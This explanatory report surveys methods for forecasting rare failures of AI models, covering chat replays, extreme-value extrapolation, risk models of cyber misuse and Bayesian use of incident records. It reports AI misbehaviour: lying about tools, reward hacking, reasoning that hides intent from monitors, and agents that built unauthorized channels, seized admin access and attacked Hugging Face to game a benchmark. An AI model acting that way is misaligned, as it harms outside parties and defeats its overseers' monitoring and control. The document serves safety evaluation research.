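OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them because the conversations are private. Outsiders can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of about a million that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

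Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts missed the real failure rates in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. For a given kind of failure, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

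*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. Replaying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in deployment, even though those conversations predate the behavior.

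Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Forecasts were much worse for the six categories, such as lying about tools, that are closest to agents' work. WildChat contains little work of that kind, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

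Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairwise rankings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, influence both rankings, which is a more cautious explanation than that ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behavior. An OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order, but the two judges could share a bias.

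### Failures that a replay can miss

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so those need other methods. Replays also mostly reveal everyday problems. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi describes the GPT-5.5 results as "fully mundane alignment concerns on ordinary prompts".

Old conversations can't show what users will ask once a model gains new abilities or tools. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how the new model's answers would change what the user says next. In preliminary tests, using several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those tests covered chat rather than long-running agents.

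Graders may become less reliable too. Many look for signs of intent in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior, the 53% drop in serious flags would overstate the improvement. The share caught would need to have fallen by about half to explain the whole drop.

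Predicting new kinds of failure depends on the audit. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for their prediction of no new misalignment at 2.86 per 100,000, based on the size of their sample. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found none. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least 10 times, and the only evidence for this is that it would have detected calculator hacking, a fairly common failure.

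OpenAI tested something similar on its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of one known kind of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of serious cases at least 2 out of 4 for severity, but it rated fewer than half of them 3 or higher. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of the serious ones. The company was developing further stages to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

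## Extrapolating from tests to rare failures

Failures too rare for a replay to measure still matter after release. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), people use language models so much that events that never appeared during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. A test of a thousand prompts can provide evidence about these failures if it measures how close each prompt came to causing one.

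### Elicitation probability

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a reply to it contains the failure. Testing each prompt with a single reply almost never distinguishes an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of zero.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With ordinary random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them.

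Sampling that many replies takes a lot of computation, and even 10,000 are too few to reliably detect a probability much below 1 in 10,000. To find the probability of a specific sentence, researchers can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the probability of any harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling.

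### The method step by step

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast those in a much larger deployment. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

1. Draw test prompts from the same distribution as real use, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* but has no upper limit.
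3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share *S* of all prompts that score at least as high as each. In a test of 1,000 prompts, *S* is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. For a deployment of *n* prompts, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score: ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

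The result is the elicitation probability that one in *n* prompts should reach, which is a forecast for the riskiest prompt in the deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the values themselves. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding *x* is

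1 − exp(−*e*^(−(*x* − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its location and spread. For large *x*, this is almost exactly *e*^(−(*x* − μ)/β), and the log of that expression is a straight line in *x*.

Jones and colleagues offer only an analogy to explain why elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel type. In training, a language model's average prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computing used. Searching through more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimization, so −ln *p* for the riskiest prompt might fall as a power of *n*, which is the relationship the fitted line implies.

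Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the ten highest scores lie on a line. Then *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −19.5. From the one-in-100 prompt to the one-in-1,000 prompt, *p* rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so its exponent shrinks by a third. The exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.67 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and −1.78 for the one-in-100,000 prompt.

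| Prompts in deployment | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The last row is an extrapolation over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require measuring a billion elicitation probabilities.

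### Reported accuracy

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that Claude models would produce a specific harmful sentence or a key word from it. For misaligned actions, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The tests had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the deployments usually had 10,000 to 90,000.

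The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts missed. The alternative method fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Behavior | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, specific text | Risk of the riskiest prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse, key word | Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, specific text | Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
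| Misaligned answers | Risk of the riskiest prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers | Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

Developers need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the error was a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.1.

The factor of 47 is an average over very uneven errors. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Some of the probabilities were tiny, though, and a large relative error in a tiny probability may not matter to a developer.

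Accuracy depended more on the number of test prompts than on how far the forecast extrapolated. With 1,000 test prompts, the typical error was a factor of 19 for a deployment of 10,000 prompts and 16 for one of 90,000. With 100 test prompts, the typical error for a deployment of 10,000 was a factor of 141.

In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a deployment prompt failed more than half the time even though every test prompt had failed less than half the time.

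### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they leaned toward caution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain this by splitting the error in the score of the riskiest prompt into parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

The *rank term* is present even if the scores follow a perfect straight line. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the one-in-1,000 score, but on average it is the one-in-1,780 score. This makes the line too high and too steep. Fitting the line by predicting ln *S* from the score, then solving for the score, makes it steeper still.

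The average size of this bias, relative to the slope of the tail, depends only on how many scores the forecaster fits and how much larger the deployment is than the test. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the expected highest score from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment has. In the example above, that would turn a true risk of about 1 in 210 into a forecast of 1 in 60. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias on average.

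The *curvature term* appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. For example, the maximum of samples from a normal distribution tends toward the Gumbel type, as the theory requires, but the distribution's log survival keeps curving downward, so the method forecasts too high. If the tail is heavier than the line, the method forecasts too low.

The *occupancy term* is the dangerous one. It arises when real use includes a rare kind of prompt with a high failure rate and the test happens to include none. If such prompts have a share ε of real use, the chance that a test of *m* prompts misses them all and a deployment of *N* prompts doesn't is

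(1 − ε)^*m* × [1 − (1 − ε)^*N*].

If one prompt in 10,000 is of a rare kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to those scores would contain no information about the rare kind, however well it fit.

Schwarzer and Niekum also checked forecasts on real prompts that WildChat's moderation data marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for each of the 11 models was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the actual risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. These were very small tests of one narrow behavior, but they show that a developer can't rely on the rank term to keep forecasts from being too low.

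### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between forecast and actual scores.

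A model could become more predictable by failing more often. In one early run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

In their main language-model experiment, they gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against the model, so most test sets of 44 contained none, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, or the typical error nearly 8-fold. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the risk just as much but reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, with software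 agents navigating a grid with traps, the new method improved the forecast 14-fold and ordinary training improved it 15-fold, but the new method did better after a simple correction to both forecasts.

In the method's first runs on real prompts, the trained models had very low measured risk, but their replies consisted mostly of asterisks. A version that limits changes to the model kept replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum have not tested training on models above 8 billion parameters.

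Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model in the same family. That model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. A developer that uses the method would need to run similar checks and repeat its other safety tests on the altered model.

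### Average rate times volume

A simpler forecast multiplies the average failure rate in a test by the number of prompts in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes this approach, sending each prompt many times and treating every reply as an independent trial. If the rate is one failure per million prompts and users send a million prompts a day, the expected number is one failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on a given day. As with incident counts, clustering would make the daily number vary more.

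This works well for failures that turn up dozens of times in the test. For rarer ones, the result depends heavily on whether the test happened to include the riskiest prompts. The table continues the earlier example and compares forecasts for a billion prompts.

| Method | Forecast failures in a billion prompts |
|---|---|
| One reply to each test prompt, almost certainly with no failure | 0, with an upper bound of 3 million by the rule of three |
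| Average elicitation probability of the 1,000 test prompts × volume | 170 |
| Average along the fitted curve × volume | 1,300 |

The last forecast is about eight times the one above it because nine-tenths of the expected failures come from prompts riskier than any in the test. Most tests of 1,000 prompts contain few or none of these, so multiplying their average risk by volume gives too low a number. The occasional test that includes a very risky prompt gives far too high a number, so this method is right only when averaged over many tests.

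The two approaches also measure different things. An attacker can easily exploit a single prompt that works 45% of the time once someone shares it, but would find it hard to exploit a thousand failures spread over a billion prompts.

### Applying the method to a new generation

A developer can't reuse the curve it fitted to the previous model, because two models with equal scores on an ordinary test can differ in their rare failures. In Angell and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of requests when they gave only their most likely answer to each. After 10,000 answers per request, the share rose to 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

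Corrections for the old model's forecast errors only partly carry over to the new model. The developer can apply the method to 1,000 logged prompts from the old model and compare the forecast with elicitation probabilities measured on a much larger sample of the logs. It can then apply the same rank correction to the new model, after rescaling it to the slope of the new curve. The other errors vary by model. For five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from smallest to largest, Schwarzer and Niekum found worst underestimates by factors of 55, 5, 34, 160 and 246, so one model's error is little help in predicting the next one's.

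Predecessors' records are more useful for choosing the test prompts. Usage logs show what people ask, which is how deployment simulation uses them, and incident records show which rare kinds of prompt have caused failures. If one of these kinds makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a random test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it, but the developer can collect about 1,000 examples from 10 million logged conversations and fit a separate curve to them. A billion real prompts would include about 100,000 of this kind, so the developer needs to extrapolate this curve over only two orders of magnitude instead of six. The developer can then take the higher of the two forecasts for the riskiest prompt, or add the expected failures from each kind in proportion to its share of use.

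The test should also cover different wordings of the same request, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites can change elicitation probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

A forecast can be wrong even when the logs closely match future use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their extreme scores. A new kind of prompt that makes up two in a billion conversations would barely change the overall mix, but it could determine the highest risk among a billion prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test their method under such shifts, and they expect attackers to adapt their prompts to each new model.

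## Failures that earlier generations were not capable of

Extrapolating from tests to rare failures works only for things the tested model can already do. A new generation may be the first able to cause some kind of harm, or the first with the access needed to cause it. Earlier generations then have no recorded incidents of that harm because they could not have caused it.

### Counting opportunities

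Call a task an *opportunity* for a given failure if the model has both the ability and the access to cause it. Then

failure rate = opportunities per task × chance of failure per opportunity.

Suppose the failure is deleting a customer's database without permission, and the previous generation completed 10 million tasks without doing so. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 per million tasks. The new generation has the ability and access to delete a database in 1% of its tasks. If it is no more likely than its predecessor to do so without permission when it can, the upper bound on its failure rate depends on how many of the predecessor's tasks also gave it that ability and access.

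| Opportunities in the old model's 10 million tasks | Upper bound on the chance of failure per opportunity | Upper bound for the new model, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |

The old model has no failures in any row, but its bound of 0.3 per million carries over to the new model only in the first row. In the last row, the old model would have had a clean record whatever the chance of failure per opportunity, so under Bayes' rule the record leaves the prior unchanged.

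A hierarchical model can handle failures that earlier generations were not capable of if it measures exposure by counting opportunities for the failure to occur. If it counts tasks instead, each additional generation without the failure lowers the forecast, even if none of those generations was capable of it. Test scores don't solve the problem either, because when all earlier failure rates are zero, a developer can't use those rates to learn how scores relate to failures.

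The developer can often estimate the two factors separately. Usage logs show how often agents had permission to delete databases, and capability evaluations show whether they could do it. The developer can measure the chance of failure per opportunity by giving the new model both the permission and the know-how in a sealed test environment.

Failed attempts are useful evidence too, because a more capable model may succeed where its predecessor failed. If the old model tried to delete a database 50 times in its 10 million tasks and failed each time, a record of only actual harm would omit all 50 attempts.

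### SaferAI's method

If there are no past attempts to count, a forecaster can estimate each step between a model's abilities and the harm. SaferAI, a research organization, has developed a method that it has mainly applied to criminals and states misusing AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, defined by a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack.
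2. Split it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the stages that must succeed and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers without useful AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose a benchmark that is relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task in the benchmark.
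6. Combine the answers into a range for yearly damage.

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four quantities by 30%, the damage rises to $28.6 million, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.9. Errors multiply in the same way, so if experts overestimate every quantity by 30%, their damage estimate will be nearly three times too high.

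The final step uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from each one to those that depend on it. The network starts with the benchmark results, and the chance of success at each stage of an attack depends on one of these results and on success at the previous stage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of damage that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

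### A pilot with one benchmark

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the fifth step on one quantity, the chance that a criminal group successfully creates and deploys malware. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

In a two-hour online workshop, experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a language model that could solve a given puzzle but nothing harder. They did this for five of the puzzles, which had taken humans from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve. Their starting point, a 25% chance of success without AI, came from an earlier forecasting study.

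The team invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, seven finished, and the team excluded responses from two who had misread the question. The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the language models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

The experts worked in two groups, whose final estimates differed widely. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group estimated 55%, 60% and 60%, while two in the other both estimated 33%. The average of 48% was not close to any of these estimates. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a capable model. The second thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messier work of developing real malware.

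Discussion had also made the estimates within each group more similar. One expert went from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. The five estimates are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five.

Murray and colleagues use the term *inference gap* for the difference between a test result and what it means in the real world. They argue that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't narrow it, and recommend experiments that measure how much AI improves people's performance on realistic tasks.

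### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

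With the best AI available in October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected damage was even higher for an AI that could solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a second benchmark based on real software flaws.

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human estimates of the total increase in damage were larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the same is true of the other scenarios, most of the published increases are too small.

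Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the method uses a distribution with a mean of

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6.

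Suppose the most likely damage without AI is 2, in a range from 1 to 15, with a mean of 4. If a simulated expert also gives 2 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 1 to 3, the mean drops to 2, so the expected damage is halved even though the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

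### Checking the estimates

The natural way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that AI risk modeling still lacks this kind of validation. The catastrophes the models are meant to anticipate haven't occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes another Bayesian network, also leaves checks against new incidents to future research.

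There is more data on ordinary cybercrime, but Jackson and colleagues found that estimates of the damage vary greatly between sources. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

Murray and colleagues propose that a model's authors review it if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but the yearly figures don't change. This check could expose a very large error, but ransom payments fluctuate too much from year to year for it to reliably distinguish a 10% rise from a 40% one.

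Checks for internal consistency don't need outcome data, and the December estimates fail some of them. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although by assumption it could solve all the easier ones too. One human expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

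The benchmarks also can't distinguish between models that solve every task, so two such models receive the same risk estimate even if one is far more capable. The forecaster then needs a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates.

The approach has most trouble with harms that have never happened. For an existing kind of attack, experts can estimate how much AI multiplies the baseline, but if nobody has made such an attack before, the baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts would instead have to estimate the absolute number of attacks, which is harder. They add that threats nobody has imagined would need a different approach.

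### How far evaluations lag behind

Even a good risk model will give a forecast that is too low if evaluators haven't noticed a new ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the delay in noticing. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators report the highest level that any test detects. A test can miss an ability but can't detect one that the AI model lacks, so the reported level is a lower bound.

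If the true level is *y* and the tests have sensitivity *r* at every level, the chance that they detect the crossing of a threshold *y*\* is

1 − exp[−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)].

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and each generation raises the true level by 2 units. A generation 2 units past the threshold has a 37% chance of going undetected, and the next has a 14% chance. The probability of detecting the crossing reaches 95% when the model is 3/*r*, or 6 units, past the threshold. On average, the reported level is about 2 units, or one generation, too low.

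If evaluators have no tests above some level, *r* is zero there. The reported level then stops rising while the true level keeps rising, so the gap grows with every generation. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe abilities. In practice, *r* will be hard to measure. The single scale is also a simplification, since a model may improve at hacking but not at biology.

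Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated delays in noticing that AI had crossed a threshold, using data from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. With limited budgets, the usual way of tracking risks led to substantial delays. Bova recommends wider use of METR's logistic estimator, which fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The curve uses results from tasks of many lengths, so it depends less on whether the model happens to pass one of the hardest tests.

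### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. A forecaster who looked only for earlier attacks of this kind would have found none.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs an attack by AI agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. It seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the benchmark scored the agents, so that they could cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to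 solve as intended.

There were warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. The table combines dates from METR with two Axios reports, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start using unauthorized message boards |
| June 26 | A model gains administrator access to an internal software repository |
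| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| Early July | Agents overload the repository and cause an outage |
| July 6 | OpenAI has cleared the message board and fixed the flaw that the agents were using |
| July 8 | Agents create a new message board by a different method |
| July 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |

By early July, agents had already communicated without permission and gained unauthorized access. A risk model that split the failure into steps could have assigned high probabilities to both steps. The main uncertainty would have been whether agents with those advantages would attack an outside company.

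METR's figures suggest that the chance of failure per opportunity was very high. At most about 6% of the agents in the evaluation joined the message board, but of 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. The agents were persuading one another and assigning each other work, so these were not 533 independent trials, and a different group might have behaved differently as a whole.

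The attempted fix also shows that a forecast depends on how the incident record defines a failure. If the record had counted only uses of the flaw that OpenAI repaired, a forecaster could reasonably have expected no more failures after July 6. But agents set up unauthorized channels again two days later, and a record that counted such channels regardless of method would have supported a much higher forecast.

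These signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. Nobody has published how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident, so an outsider can't calculate how much the June alert should have raised the forecast. OpenAI concluded afterwards that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but one of the outside investigators wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

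Records from released products would have been little help. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that normally block hacking. A developer would therefore need to include training runs, internal tests and unreleased models in its incident record, and count their exposure separately from that of ordinary use.

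Forecasters now have more cases to work with. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites reports of other incidents during cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. To calculate a failure rate from these incidents, forecasters would also need to know how many test runs gave agents a similar opportunity but ended without an incident.

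## Combining the sources when they disagree

Almost any way of combining a new model's test results with its predecessors' incident record gives a similar forecast when the two agree, but when they disagree, the forecast depends mostly on how much weight the developer gives the older record.

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A trial of a new drug usually needs a control group, and earlier trials may have given the same control treatment to hundreds of patients. Using those earlier results lets doctors enroll fewer new patients, but it can mislead them if the earlier patients differed from the new ones.

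Statisticians call this disagreement *prior-data conflict*. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, measure its strength by how unusual the new data would be if the prior were right. They treat conflict as a matter of degree because small samples can look extreme by chance.

The latest generation of the invented developer's model failed 30 times in 10 million conversations, or 3 times per million. Suppose the developer simulates a million conversations with the next generation. If the failure rate hasn't changed, there is a 35% chance of 4 or more failures but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of 12 or more. The calculations below first treat simulated failures as real, then allow for errors in the simulator.

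### Discounting the old record

The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1:

prior for λ ∝ (likelihood of λ given the old data)^α × initial prior.

Old records count as much as new ones if α is 1 and have no effect if α is 0. *hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends trying several values of α to see how much the answer changes.

With a nearly flat initial prior, the power prior for the developer's failure rate is a gamma distribution, Gamma(30α, 10α). The first parameter acts as a count of failures and the second as a count of conversations in millions, so the mean is the first divided by the second. To update the distribution, the developer adds the new failures to the first parameter and the new conversations, in millions, to the second.

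| α | What the old record counts as | Estimate per million after 4 failures | Estimate per million after 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 failures in 10 million | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 3 failures in 1 million | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | Nothing | 4.0 | 12.0 |

The choice of α implies a belief about how much generations differ. For normally distributed data, each fixed α corresponds exactly to a fixed amount of variation between data sets, as Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, point out. On the log scale, the old rate has a count variance of 1/30. If the log rate changes between generations with standard deviation ω, then

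α = (1/30)/(1/30 + ω²).

If one standard deviation is a factor of two, ω is 0.69 and α is 0.065, so the 30 old failures count as about 2. More old conversations would hardly raise this effective count, as in the hierarchical model, so the developer has to lower α as its logs grow. With ten times as many old conversations, α would be 0.007.

A fixed α also gives the old record the same weight whether or not the new data agree with it. The *normalized power prior* is meant to fix this by treating α as unknown and estimating it from the data. But Pawel and colleagues show that with a uniform prior on α, the mean rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 even when two enormous data sets match perfectly, probably because two data sets are too few to show how much data sets vary. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that if the data sets differ at all, the learned α approaches zero as they grow.

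The *commensurate prior* centers the new rate on the old one:

ln λ(new) ~ Normal(ln λ(old), 1/κ).

Here κ is a precision, so 1/κ equals ω². This is the drift model without a trend, with a prior on how far rates move. By default, the software by Alt and colleagues gives a 10% probability to values of κ near 200, where the two rates typically differ by about 7%. The other 90% goes to a distribution with a median of 3.4, where the rates typically differ by a factor of 1.7.

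The commensurate prior was designed for a single old data set, and Alt and colleagues know of no formal version that handles several. Their software treats all the old data sets as having the same underlying rates, so it would pool earlier model generations even if their rates differed.

### The robust mixture

A *meta-analytic-predictive prior* is the forecast that a hierarchical model makes for a new trial from the earlier ones. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, proposed adding a vague prior to it so that the analysis reacts faster to conflict:

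prior = *w* × informed prior + (1 − *w*) × vague prior.

The vague part's weight, 1 − *w*, is the probability that the old data are irrelevant to the new trial, according to Weber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*. Let *m* be the probability that each part assigned to the new data before they arrived. Bayes' rule then changes the informed part's weight to

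*w*′ = *w* *m*(informed)/[*w* *m*(informed) + (1 − *w*) *m*(vague)].

Weber and colleagues describe a trial of secukinumab, a drug for an inflammatory disease, that used data on 513 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. Because response rates had varied between those trials, the resulting prior carried only as much information as data from 43 patients. That still allowed the new trial to give placebo to just 6 patients, compared with 24 who received the drug.

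One of the 6 placebo patients responded, as doctors had expected from the prior. In *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) calculate what would have happened if 4 had responded. Starting from 75%, the weight on the informed part of the prior would have fallen to 48%, and the estimated response rate would have been 47%. Without a vague part, the estimate would have been 31%.

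Suppose the invented developer puts 80% of the weight on Gamma(30, 10), its old record at full strength, and 20% on Gamma(1, 0.1), a vague prior worth one failure, with a mean of 10 per million. The informed part gives a 16.0% chance of exactly 4 failures, and the vague part gives 6.2%. If the simulation shows 4 failures, the informed part's weight rises to

0.8 × 0.160/(0.8 × 0.160 + 0.2 × 0.062) = 0.91.

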